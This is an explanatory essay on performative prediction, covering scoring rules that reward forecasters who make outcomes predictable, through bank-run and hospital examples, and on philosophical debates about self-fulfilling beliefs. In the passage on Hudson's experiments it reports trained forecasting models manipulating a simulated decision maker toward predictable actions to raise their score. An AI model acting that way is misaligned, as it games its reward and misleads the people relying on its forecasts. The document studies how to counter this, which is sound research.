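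The quadratic score of an accurate forecast is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the chance that the same candidate would win both times if the election were run twice independently. That chance is 48 per cent in the two-horse race and 53.5 per cent in the election with a clear favourite. Someone who wants to guess the winner would call the election with a favourite more predictable, while someone who wants to rule candidates out might say the opposite, and both uses of the word are equally legitimate.

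In many other cases, all even-handed rules must agree on which forecast earns more. With three outcomes, if one forecast has both a higher largest probability and a higher sum of its two largest probabilities, it earns more under every even-handed, strictly proper rule when both forecasts are accurate.

The clear favourite, for example, passes this test against (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), since its largest probability is 0.70 rather than 0.5 and its two largest add up to 0.85 rather than 0.8. It scores higher for the same reason as with two outcomes. The forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is a weighted average of the three forecasts that give 0.70 to one candidate and 0.15 to each of the others, with weights of 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11. All three get the same score, so by strict convexity their average must score lower.

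The test cannot rank the two-horse race, because its top probability is smaller (0.49 against 0.70) but its top two probabilities have a larger total (0.98 against 0.85). Even-handed rules can disagree only when the two comparisons conflict like this. Even then, the logarithmic and quadratic scores disagree only if the conflict is fairly evenly balanced.

The claim about near-certainty also fails under both of these scores. Suppose the two accurate forecasts are (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.55, 0.45, 0). The first puts the leading candidate closer to certain victory, but it scores lower: 0.440 against 0.505 under the quadratic score, and −0.950 against −0.688 under the logarithmic score. In both cases, ruling out a win for C outweighs the leader's loss of five percentage points. To rank fixed points by the probability of their most likely outcome, a designer would have to use the zero-one score,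 which is proper but not strictly proper.

The claims coincide if some fixed point makes an outcome certain. Such a fixed point is at a corner of the triangle, so it is extreme and has zero entropy. Under an even-handed, strictly proper rule, it also scores higher than any fixed point that leaves some doubt. The corners all score the same, and every uncertain forecast is a weighted average of them, so strict convexity makes its score lower than theirs.

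### Announcing more than the truth

So far we have assumed that the forecaster chooses among accurate forecasts, but she doesn't have to. She can announce any p, and her expected score is S(p, f(p)). In the bank example, the forecast that maximizes this score is not a fixed point.

Suppose the forecaster starts at the fixed point 0.9 and exaggerates slightly, announcing 0.91. More depositors withdraw, and the probability of a bank run rises to 0.906. Her forecast is now too high by about 0.004, but the outcome has become more predictable.

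The forecaster's expected score is G(f(p)) minus a penalty for inaccuracy. Under the quadratic score, raising her prediction from 0.9 to 0.91 increases G(f(p)) from 0.82 to about 0.83, while the penalty is only 0.00003 because it depends on the square of a small error.

Her score keeps rising until her forecast reaches 1, which scores higher than any other forecast. If she announces that a run is certain, its true probability becomes 0.946. G(f(p)) is then 0.898 and the penalty is 0.006, so her score is 0.892, compared with 0.82 at the fixed point.

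She can exaggerate in the other direction too. Starting from 0.1, her best low forecast under the quadratic score is about 0.03. This makes the true probability of a run 0.08 and earns her about 0.844.

Under the logarithmic score, she would still exaggerate but stop short of certainty, because announcing certainty here would carry a 5.4 per cent chance of an infinitely bad score. The figures below come from maximizing S(p, f(p)) for the bank's reaction function, separately at each end.

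| | Announced probability | True probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, best low forecast | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.844 |
| Quadratic, best high forecast | 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |
| Logarithmic, best low forecast | 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| Logarithmic, best high forecast | 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 |

With exaggeration, the safe bank and the ruined one therefore no longer tie. The forecaster does best under both scores by predicting a run.

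The high end wins because depositors respond more strongly there. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate how fast the expected score changes as the forecast changes. With two outcomes, their formula is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

Here f′(p) is the rate at which the true probability moves with the forecast, G′(p) is the slope of the honest-score curve, and G″(p) is the rate at which that slope changes. At a fixed point, f(p) − p is zero, so only f′(p)G′(p) remains.

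Under the quadratic score, the honest-score curve is equally steep at 0.1 and 0.9, with slopes of −1.6 and 1.6, but depositors react more strongly to a change in the forecast at 0.9. Each percentage point added to the forecast there raises the true probability by 0.64 points, whereas each point taken off at 0.1 lowers it by only 0.40. The forecaster's score therefore starts to rise at a rate of 1.02 when she exaggerates upwards from 0.9, but only 0.64 when she exaggerates downwards from 0.1.

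Whether the forecaster helps or harms the bank depends entirely on its reaction function, f(p), and specifically on whether depositors are easier to sway at the low or high end of the probability range. Replacing f(p) with its mirror image, 1 − f(1 − p), moves the fixed points to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and makes depositors respond more strongly at the low end. The same forecaster would then announce that a run was impossible.

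A forecaster can gain from exaggerating even when there is only one fixed point. Chan studies a case in which an event's probability moves part of the way from its starting value towards the forecast. Suppose it starts at 0.7 and moves a quarter of the way. The only fixed point is 0.7, where an accurate forecast earns a quadratic score of 0.58. Chan's formula gives 0.8 as the best forecast when there is no penalty for misreporting. The true probability is then 0.725, so the forecast is wrong by 7.5 percentage points, but the expected score rises to 0.59.

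If the probability starts below 0.5, the forecaster understates it instead. But Chan finds that she moves her announcement towards 0.5 when confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. She does this because sounding too confident would make the result harder to predict.

The highest-scoring forecast can be far from the only fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an event whose true probability is 0.024 if the forecaster announces 0. That probability rises by 0.97 points for each point in the forecast until it reaches 0.8, and then stays there. The only fixed point is 0.8, which earns a quadratic score of 0.68. If she announces 0, she is wrong by only 0.024 and earns 0.952. A forecaster can thus be drawn to a nearly accurate forecast far from any fixed point for the same reason that she is drawn to an extreme fixed point.

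Perdomo gives an example with no fixed point. The true probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. As with the central bank's trigger, a forecaster can be accurate on average by randomising between 0.5 and a number just above 0.5, but her expected quadratic score is then about 0.5, close to the worst she could get. If she announces either 0 or 1, her forecast is wrong by 0.01 and her expected score is 0.98, so she is again indifferent between making the event almost impossible and almost certain.

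## Whether another scoring rule could remove the preference

The forecaster prefers extreme fixed points because the honest-score curve G bends upwards. A rule with a flat G would remove this preference. Every accurate forecast would earn the same score, so she would have no reason to predict a bank run rather than a quiet week if either prediction would come true.

No strictly proper rule has a flat G. Suppose every accurate forecast has an expected score of k. The expected score from announcing 0.6 is a linear function of the true probability q. It equals k at q = 0.6, and under a proper rule it can't exceed k at any other q. A straight line that reaches its maximum between its endpoints must be flat, so the forecaster scores k whatever happens. The same is true of every announcement except 0 and 1, where the designer can still penalize her for being certain and wrong. A rule with a flat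 G therefore gives her no reason to prefer an accurate forecast to any other forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

No strictly proper rule can even make the bank's three fixed points earn the same expected score. The middle point is a weighted average of the outer two, so if G were equal at the outer two, strict convexity would make it lower at the middle one. With two outcomes, G therefore takes any value at most twice. With three outcomes, it can take the same value more often. Under the quadratic score, for example, all forecasts at the same distance from the centre of the triangle of possible forecasts earn the same, so the forecaster could be indifferent between any number of fixed points on one circle around that centre.

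Shrinking the scores doesn't help either. Dividing every score by a thousand weakens the preference and the reward for accuracy by the same factor, so a forecaster who maximises her expected score behaves exactly as before.

### Paying for the outcome

A designer who can't flatten the curve G(p) can still tilt it by paying the forecaster an extra amount c whenever a run occurs, whatever she announced. This adds c·p to G(p) and, like the investor's bonus for success, leaves the rule strictly proper. If c is negative, the forecaster is charged when a run occurs.

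Tilting can give any two fixed points the same expected score. If the bank's upper fixed point were 0.91, for example, subtracting 0.02 from the quadratic score whenever a run occurred would cancel its advantage over 0.1. But the designer would have to know the exact fixed points, and doesn't know the reaction function that determines them. It is more realistic to use the penalty to make the forecaster prefer the better end of the probability scale.

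If she kept to accurate forecasts, any charge would break the tie between 0.1 and 0.9. But she can raise her expected score by exaggerating, to 0.892 at the high end and 0.844 at the low end. The probability of a run is then 0.946 at the high end and 0.082 at the low end, so a charge of c lowers her expected score by 0.946c or 0.082c. The low end gives the higher expected score once c exceeds about 0.056. With a charge of 0.06, she expects 0.839 at the low end and 0.835 at the high end, so she announces a risk of about 0.03.

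That is a narrow margin, and it depends on how the depositors react. A charge of 2 would be safer. The slope of the quadratic G is never more than 2, so subtracting 2p makes it decrease from 0 to 1, and she then prefers the lowest fixed point whatever the reaction function. Under the logarithmic score, no finite charge guarantees this, because the slope of G grows without limit as p approaches 1.

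The designer must also know which outcome is good. This is easy for a bank run but much harder for an election, or for a question with thousands of possible answers. The charge also gives the forecaster a deliberate stake in the outcome. She already had an accidental one, since after announcing 0.9 under the plain quadratic score, she gets 1.6 more if there is a run than if there isn't. Replacing that stake with a deliberate one is an improvement only if the designer has described the good outcome properly. If the description is just "no run", a newspaper could satisfy it by getting the bank's doors locked.

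### Exponential rules

The forecaster's stake in the outcome is also what makes her exaggerate. At a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the rate of change of her expected score must be zero, so the earlier formula gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The forecaster's error is f′(p), the strength of the public's reaction, multiplied by the ratio of the curve's slope to its curvature. For the quadratic score, that ratio is p − 0.5, so the error can be up to half of f′(p). For the logarithmic score, the ratio is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.224 in absolute value. To make forecasts more accurate, a designer needs a curve with high curvature relative to its slope.

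The exponential curve G(p) = exp(Kp)/K does this at every p, because its slope is exp(Kp) and its curvature is K exp(Kp), so the ratio of slope to curvature is always 1/K. Oesterheld and colleagues use such rules to prove that with two outcomes, the designer can make the error as small as desired, given a limit on how strongly people react. With K = 10, the forecaster at the bank would announce 0.975 and bring about a probability of 0.938. With K = 100, she would announce 0.915 and bring about 0.909.

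These rules fix the accuracy and make the preference far worse:

| Fixed point | G = exp(10p)/10 | G = exp(10(1 − p))/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 810 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 810 | 0.27 |

A designer who knows that runs are bad can use the mirror-image rule in the last column. The forecaster would then announce a risk of 0.063 when the true risk was 0.088, which is fairly accurate and keeps the risk low, as the designer wants. In theory, this nearly solves the two-outcome problem for any designer who knows which outcome is better.

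The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies greatly with the true probability. With K = 10, overstating the risk by a given amount lowers the expected score about 3,000 times as much when the true probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with this kind of guarantee, the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They point out that an AI trained on such a rule might forecast poorly where the penalties are small.

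With three outcomes the approach fails. For any given limit on how strongly people react (the Lipschitz constant), no proper rule can guarantee an error below a certain size. The error in the proof is small, about 0.013 times the Lipschitz constant when people react weakly, so the theorem leaves open whether some rule could keep errors small enough to be useful. Errors under an ordinary rule, the quadratic score, are larger. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a random linear reaction, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

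### A fixed fee and an audit

Chan goes back to the flat fee and relies on possible audits to keep the expert honest. After the forecast, someone may check her report, much as investigators might subpoena a bank's documents, and fine her for misreporting. The chance of catching her rises with the gap between her announcement and p, the event's probability before anyone forecast it, and is zero only if the two match.

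Adding audits to a strictly proper rule reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Take the earlier event that starts at 0.7 and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Without audits, the best forecast under the quadratic score is 0.8. If the expected fine is twice the squared gap, the best forecast falls to 0.733, and if it is twenty times the squared gap, to 0.705. A larger fine brings the best forecast closer to 0.7 but never all the way, because as the gap narrows, the fine shrinks with its square while the gain from exaggerating shrinks only in proportion to it. Chan proves that some exaggeration remains optimal under every strictly proper rule, however large the fine, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

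The proposed solution is to replace the expert's score with a constant fee and keep the audits. Her announcement then affects only the expected fine, so she announces p. Many human experts already work on roughly these terms, with a salary and some risk of disgrace.

The fine works only if the auditor can identify a false forecast. Chan concedes that the fine implicitly requires knowledge of p, that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. An auditor who finds incriminating notes could catch a liar without knowing p, but this doesn't work on an expert who keeps no notes.

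A deeper problem is that the model defines an honest forecast as the probability before the expert announces it, which may be wrong once she has. In the version where confident forecasts make supporters complacent, announcing 0.9 lowers an event's probability from 0.9 to 0.644. The fee and the audit would still lead her to announce 0.9. They remove her preference for predictable outcomes, but only by leading her to give a forecast that she knows will mislead her readers.

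### A forecast for each decision

Changing the question put to the forecaster may work better than changing the scoring rule. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of dying exceeds 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any figure up to 70 per cent leads to a 90 per cent risk and any higher figure to a 20 per cent risk. The forecaster scores best by predicting exactly 70 per cent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care, so nine in ten of these patients die.

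Now suppose the hospital asks for two forecasts, one for each possible decision. The pair "90 per cent without extra care, 20 per cent with it" is accurate whatever the hospital decides. This works because the forecasts affect the patient only through the decision. Boeken and colleagues say that the decision then separates the forecast from the outcome. They prove that if we know only which variables affect which others, an accurate forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when this kind of separation holds. Separation fails if the forecast also affects the patient in another way, for example by frightening her. It can also fail if an unmeasured factor influences both the decision and the patient's survival.

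The forecaster may not report an accurate pair even if one exists. The hospital can score only the forecast for the decision it makes, and she influences that decision. If she is honest, the hospital gives extra care, the risk is 20 per cent and her expected quadratic score is 0.68. If she instead claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds it and so can't test that claim. The risk is then 90 per cent, as she forecast, and her expected score is 0.82.

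She may even score higher with a false forecast that the hospital does test. Suppose the hospital is short of beds and gives no extra care to any patient whose forecast risk without it is at least 95 per cent. An honest forecast of 90 per cent leads to extra care and a score of 0.68. If she says 95 per cent, the patient gets no extra care and she scores 0.815, even though her forecast is five percentage points too high.

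Boeken and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. It applies to any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of one situation can score higher than an accurate forecast of another, and all the standard rules fit that description. For every such rule, people could react to forecasts in a way that makes a wrong forecast score best. This is true even of forecasts about the decision actually taken, and even when the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. To guarantee that this won't happen, a designer must either know more about how people react or score something other than a single outcome. The paper offers a solution of each kind.

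The first assumes that the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast result, and pays the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. If she receives 1 when the patient survives and 0 otherwise, she expects 0.8 with extra care and 0.1 without it, so she gives forecasts that lead to extra care. But she expects the same payment from any forecasts that lead to extra care, even if she claims that the risk with it is 50 per cent. To give her a reason to state the true risk of 20 per cent, the hospital can add a strictly proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and some amount smaller than the gap between the two expected payments. The gap here is 0.7, so a bonus of between 0 and 0.5 cannot make her prefer that extra care be withheld.

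This is a more careful version of the outcome payment. The hospital has to specify what it wants and know how far apart its options are. For AI systems, specifying what people want is one of the hardest parts of the problem. Hudson adds that the payment can fail if the outcome changes the decision maker's preferences or her ability to report them.

The second solution comes remarkably close to the flat rule. Boeken and colleagues propose dropping G(q), the predictability part of the expected score, and scoring the forecaster on the penalty for inaccuracy alone. The penalty depends on the unknown true probability q, but two or more outcomes of the same forecast are enough to estimate it without bias. Suppose two similar patients share a forecast p, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives. With two patients, the paper's estimator for the Brier score simplifies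 to the product of the two errors,

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

If the patients' outcomes are independent, this penalty averages (q − p)². The average is zero for every accurate forecast, however uncertain the outcome, and positive for any inaccurate one. The penalty for a single pair can be negative when one patient dies and the other survives, because the two errors have opposite signs, but that doesn't affect the incentive.

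The earlier proof against flat rules doesn't apply here because it relied on the expected score being linear in q. When the score depends on two outcomes, the expected score from a given announcement is a parabola in q, which can touch a horizontal line at one point and stay below it everywhere else.

In the bank example, the method would give all three fixed points an expected penalty of zero and every other announcement a positive penalty. The forecaster would be perfectly accurate and indifferent between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which no ordinary strictly proper rule can achieve. However, the method runs into a problem here because this run on this bank can happen only once.

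The method needs several cases that share a forecast but have independent outcomes. If the newspaper gave one forecast for two banks that always failed together, y₁ would equal y₂ and the product would become the ordinary squared error, so the old preference would return in full. This makes the method a poor fit for financial panics and a better one for patients in different hospitals.

Making the forecaster indifferent also doesn't ensure that she is honest. At the hospital, the honest pair of forecasts and the false claim about extra care both have an expected penalty of zero, because the false part concerns a decision that the hospital never takes. She no longer gains by lying, but has no incentive to be honest either. To give her one, the hospital would have to take each decision some of the time, which means withholding extra care from patients who need it.

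### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the separate forecast for each decision and adds a second forecaster. Each receives her own score minus the other's, so one can gain only what the other loses. If the first announces p₁ for the decision taken and the second announces p₂, the first expects

[G(q) − d(p₁, q)] − [G(q) − d(p₂, q)] = d(p₂, q) − d(p₁, q).

The predictability term G(q) cancels because a more predictable world raises both forecasters' ordinary scores by the same amount. Neither gains from it, so a forecaster can win only by being closer to the truth than the other. Unlike the method with two patients, this one works for an event that happens only once.

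Cancelling G isn't enough, because the decision maker also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. In the main version of the proposal, the hospital takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option and then chooses the option that looks best. Hudson looks for equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where neither forecaster can gain by changing only her own.

Suppose both forecasters correctly put the risk without extra care at 90 per cent but falsely claim that extra care would raise it to 95 per cent. The hospital withholds the extra care and both score zero. But either could switch to the true figure for extra care, 20 per cent. The hospital would then believe her, give the care, and score her against a rival who had said 95 per cent. She would win by 1.125 under the quadratic score, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium.

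Lies in the other direction fail too. Suppose both forecasters say that the risk without extra care is only 10 per cent, so the hospital withholds the extra care. If one of them switches to the true figure of 90 per cent, the hospital still acts on her rival's forecast, and she beats her rival by 1.28. Hudson proves that, if the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium and both forecasters describe that option honestly. This holds even if the decision maker doesn't tell them what she wants.

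The forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be honest about the options the decision-maker rejects, since lying about those can't raise their scores and usually doesn't lower them. If she is willing to choose at random among the options she finds acceptable, she can give them a strict incentive to be honest about all of those without risking a terrible one. If the list of options is long, she can split it in half, ask which half would lead to the better result, and repeat with that half, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

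Decision makers who don't want to ignore the more pessimistic of two forecasts can average them instead, which also works for a wide class of preferences. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to change the decision. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that averaging works again if the forecasters can form groups, because the others can then combine to profit from anyone whose lie would lead to the wrong choice.

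A further theorem covers scoring rules that treat all outcomes, all options and all forecasters alike. For such a rule to produce these results whatever consistent preferences the decision maker has, each forecaster's score must be her own proper score minus the average of her rivals' proper scores, apart from a payment that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The payments for survival described above don't contradict this, because they favour one outcome over another and the theorem doesn't cover such rules.

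Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks. The artificial world had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly initialised network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose among the actions, usually favouring those whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson trained the models to predict outcomes under the logarithmic score, and deliberately rewarded them for any effect their forecasts had on the choice of action.

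In the first experiment, models trained without a safeguard became the most accurate about the chosen action, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained on the difference between two scores grew more accurate on both measures, and the decision maker's results kept improving. This happened both when a model competed against an identical copy of itself and when dropout, which randomly changes the network, produced two different forecasts.

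The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the model's reward for influencing the choice. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as removing that reward, as one would expect, because the two methods adjust the model in almost the same way. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of competing forecasts.

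These experiments show that the training method works when the manipulation is built in and easy to measure. They are a weaker test of the theorem because the competitors were a network and its copy, while the theorem concerns separate forecasters who each know the truth and choose the best reply to the other. Hudson lists forecasters with different information as a theoretical gap and more realistic environments as the next empirical step.

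The proposal also applies only when forecasts affect outcomes only through a decision maker's choice. If the public reacts to the forecasts directly, the term G(q) still cancels, but a forecaster can win by moving the true probabilities away from her rival's forecast.

In the bank example, suppose two newspapers both announce a 0.9 risk of a run, and depositors react to the average. Both forecasts are accurate, and both newspapers score zero. If one newspaper switches to announcing 0, the average falls to 0.45 and the true probability falls to 0.415. Its forecast is then off by 0.415, but its rival's is off by 0.485, so it wins by 0.13.

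## Whether it is rational to believe the extreme fixed point

An editor who thinks the risk of a bank run is 0.8 can still print 0.9, but it is much harder to choose one's own beliefs in this way. Beliefs can also affect what they are about, however, and philosophers have asked what a person should believe when each of several different beliefs would turn out to be right if the person held it. This person faces the same problem as the forecaster, except that the goal is accuracy instead of pay.

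The question arose in epistemic utility theory, which applies decision theory to beliefs. Philosophers use it to try to establish what rationality requires of beliefs, including degrees of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains. They usually value a belief by its accuracy, which they measure with strictly proper scoring rules. The examples below use the squared difference between the degree of belief and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0. With two outcomes, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice this squared error, so both rank beliefs in the same order.

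### The leaper

Hilary Greaves published the best-known example in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Bob is working up the courage to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him. If he jumps believing to degree x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) quotes Greaves as feeling "pulled in two directions" by the case. If Bob is certain either way, his belief will match the outcome perfectly, while any doubt guarantees some error. But whatever he believes will match his actual chance, so every degree of belief seems right.

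Bob's reaction function is f(x) = x, the same as for a public that believes whatever the newspaper prints. Every degree of belief is therefore a fixed point. If he believes x, he succeeds with probability x and is off by 1 − x, or fails with probability 1 − x and is off by x. His expected squared error is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x).

This is 0.25 when x is 0.5, 0.09 when x is 0.9, and 0 when x is 0 or 1. If Bob wants only accuracy, he should be certain either that he will clear the chasm or that he will fall into it, and it makes no difference which.

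William James noticed such cases in the nineteenth century. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, quotes his advice for a climber facing a dangerous leap: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself". James adds that a climber who doubts will also be right, but will perish. He was arguing that people can have practical reasons for a belief, and the climber has an excellent one. But a climber who was sure he would fall, and did, was just as accurate as one who was sure he would survive, and did.

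### Counting a belief's influence

The calculation above lets Bob's chance of success change with his belief. Suppose instead that he already believes 0.7, so that his chance is 0.7, and he asks how accurate other beliefs would be about a man with that chance. The two methods give these expected squared errors:

| Belief | Chance moves with the belief | Chance stays at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
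| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

If the chance stays at 0.7, Bob's best belief is 0.7, because the measure is strictly proper. If he had started at 0.2, that would have been his best belief for the same reason. So he never has a reason to change his belief if he treats the chance as fixed, but he always has a reason to become certain if he accounts for how his belief affects the chance.

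Evidential decision theorists ask what to expect given that Bob holds a belief, while causal decision theorists ask what holding it would cause. The answers are the same in Bob's case because his confidence both causes his success and is evidence for it.

Carr shows this with a very similar case, in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. The causal calculation starts from your uncertainty about what your beliefs would cause. You know that you would succeed if you were certain of success and fail if you were certain of failure, but you don't know whether you would succeed if your confidence were 0.5. Either way, a confidence of 0.5 would be less accurate than either certainty, so it can't be the best choice.

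Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree when the belief is only a symptom of what makes it true. Suppose that confidence doesn't help Bob, but a good night's sleep improves both his confidence and his jumping, so that his chance of success still always equals his confidence. An evidential theorist would again favour certainty, since people who are certain are always right. A causal theorist would tell Bob to keep his confidence at 0.7, since talking himself into certainty wouldn't change how he had slept. The newspaper's case is like the original leap, however, because its published forecast affects what depositors do.

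The choice between the two columns of the table also matters for propriety, which is defined for a fixed probability. Carr points out that if influence counts, no reasonable measure of accuracy will make a belief of 0.7 look best to a person in Bob's position who holds it. Blackwell and Drucker (2017) go further in *When Propriety Is Improper* and argue that propriety can't be a norm of epistemic decision theory as they understand it. They think philosophers have been pursuing two different projects under one name.

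### An epistemic bribe

The case for counting a belief's influence on the outcome is that if the point of a belief is to be accurate, you should choose the one you know would be more accurate if you held it. Carr collects statements by leading epistemic utility theorists that seem to commit them to this view. Greaves and Wallace, for example, wrote in 2006 that being epistemically rational means doing what one can reasonably expect to have good epistemic results.

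Greaves's other famous case makes this principle look much worse. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that the child in front of her is there, each of the others will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best option is then to assign probability 0.5 to each of them coming out, for a total expected squared error of 2.5. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, the other ten will all come out. If she is also certain that they will, her only error is about the child she can see, for a total of 1.

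Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Another scoring rule might reduce the bribe but wouldn't remove it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, so Emily would never lower her credence to zero. But she would still score best with a credence of only about 0.06 that a child she can plainly see is there, which reduces her total expected penalty from 6.9 to 4.2. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case where taking the bribe is the most accurate option.

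Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects that judging beliefs by their results leads to implausible trade-offs like this one. Carr also retells an example of Berker's that involves no trade-off between beliefs. A woman has an illness from which 80 per cent of patients don't recover, but she will recover if she believes that she will. If her chance of recovery is otherwise 0.2, then a belief of 0.2 and certainty of recovery are both fixed points, with expected squared errors of 0.16 and zero. Someone who counts a belief's influence on the outcome must say that she is epistemically required to be certain. Intuitively she isn't, although she would be foolish not to try to be certain.

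A single belief can show the same fault as Emily's. Suppose the depositors take their cue from how worried the bank's manager looks, and respond to her degree of belief exactly as they responded to the newspaper's forecast. Her most accurate belief is then certainty that there will be a run, so she ought to be certain of something that she knows has a 5.4 per cent chance of not happening. Bob's most accurate beliefs are fixed points because his chance always equals his belief. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is smooth and the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, there is zero chance that the best forecast is a fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability. Counting influence therefore usually leads a person to exaggerate rather than to believe the extreme fixed point.

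Michael Caie argued in 2013 that accuracy can require a person's degrees of belief to break the laws of probability. In Carr's version of the argument, you will manage a handstand if and only if your confidence that you will is at most 0.5. Your most accurate confidence in success is 0.5, the closest you can get to 1 without failing. You will then succeed, so your most accurate confidence in failure is 0. These add up to 0.5 instead of 1, and their total squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.50 if both were 0.5. Caie accepts that such beliefs can be rational, while Carr takes the example as a reason to reject the principle that led to them.

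### Beliefs that answer to the world

Konek and Levinstein want to keep accuracy as the only basic epistemic value without having Emily take the bribe, so they distinguish the state of having a belief from the act of acquiring it. Actions are good if they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good if they fit the world. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

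A detective who wrote "butter" and then slipped some butter into the man's basket would have a perfectly accurate record, but he would have achieved this by changing the basket's contents rather than by observing them. Konek and Levinstein make a similar point about Emily. If she cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is her best action, but this is a practical judgement about what would satisfy her desires. The state she would end up in is still epistemically irrational.

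On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers, or given her evidence ought to prefer, some other state of belief to her own. She must compare those states without counting the effects of adopting them, and she must use the objective chances where she knows them, even if her own beliefs disagree. A person who assigns probability p and knows the reaction function f knows that the chance is now f(p). Under a strictly proper measure, the best belief is then f(p), so her own belief is rational only if f(p) = p.

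These are the same as the performatively stable forecasts, and the most accurate acts are the same as the performatively optimal ones. It would be rational for the manager to believe any of the bank's three fixed points, including 0.6. Any degree of belief is rational for Bob, so he may be certain, but he has no more epistemic reason to be certain than to have a degree of belief of 0.5.

Two further cases test the account. In the first, Greaves's Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In the second, which Konek and Levinstein add, the boss is certain to promote her if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to otherwise.

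| Case | Most accurate belief to adopt | Rational states of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | 0 or 1 | all |
| Emily, on the child in front of her | 0 | 1 |
| Alice, chance 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice, sharp cut-off at 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

In the last case, any belief Alice could have would give her conclusive evidence for a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't be rational, and compare her to someone choosing between two buttons when the one she doesn't prefer always pays more. They blame the world for this, not their theory. That seems fair, since the alternative isn't attractive either. If Alice took into account how her belief affects the outcome, she would settle on a belief of 0.5 in a promotion she knew she wouldn't get.

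A more practical worry is that the account doesn't explain how to reach a rational belief. If Alice's chance is 1 − x and she starts at 0.3, she ought to prefer 0.7. If she moves there, her chance falls to 0.3 and she ought to prefer 0.3 again. The only credence she could settle on is 0.5, but neither step leads her to it. Konek and Levinstein reply that epistemic rationality concerns which states to be in, not what to do, although an action can loosely be called rational if it leads to a rational state.

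### Whether accuracy is still the aim

Carr agrees that a person in Bob's position can rationally be uncertain. She gives three reasons, using the handstand example. First, you might have good evidence, from experience or a brain scan, that you are the sort of person who stays uncertain in situations like this. Second, the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, so a symmetrical belief of 0.5 should at least be allowed. Third, it would be strange for the same evidence to support complete confidence in success, complete confidence in failure, and nothing in between.

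The argument from symmetry supports 0.5 better than it supports 0.7, so it doesn't justify permitting every fixed point. For Carr, what you may believe also depends on where you started. If you would have believed 0.5 supposing your teacher's claim was true, conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires you to believe 0.5 once you learn that it is true. Jumping to certainty would break this rule, even though certainty would be accurate. Konek and Levinstein would find nothing wrong with the resulting belief.

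But Carr thinks that anyone who permits uncertainty here must stop saying that rational belief aims at accuracy. Suppose you assign success a probability of 0.5 and, holding that probability fixed, calculate that being certain of success has an expected error of 0.5. You know that if you became certain, your error would be zero. An expected value can't differ from a value you know, so the calculation can't give the expected accuracy of your becoming certain. According to Carr, it compares an abstract list of numbers with possible worlds, including worlds where nobody has those beliefs. She accepts this way of assessing beliefs but says it still needs a justification, which can't be based on accuracy.

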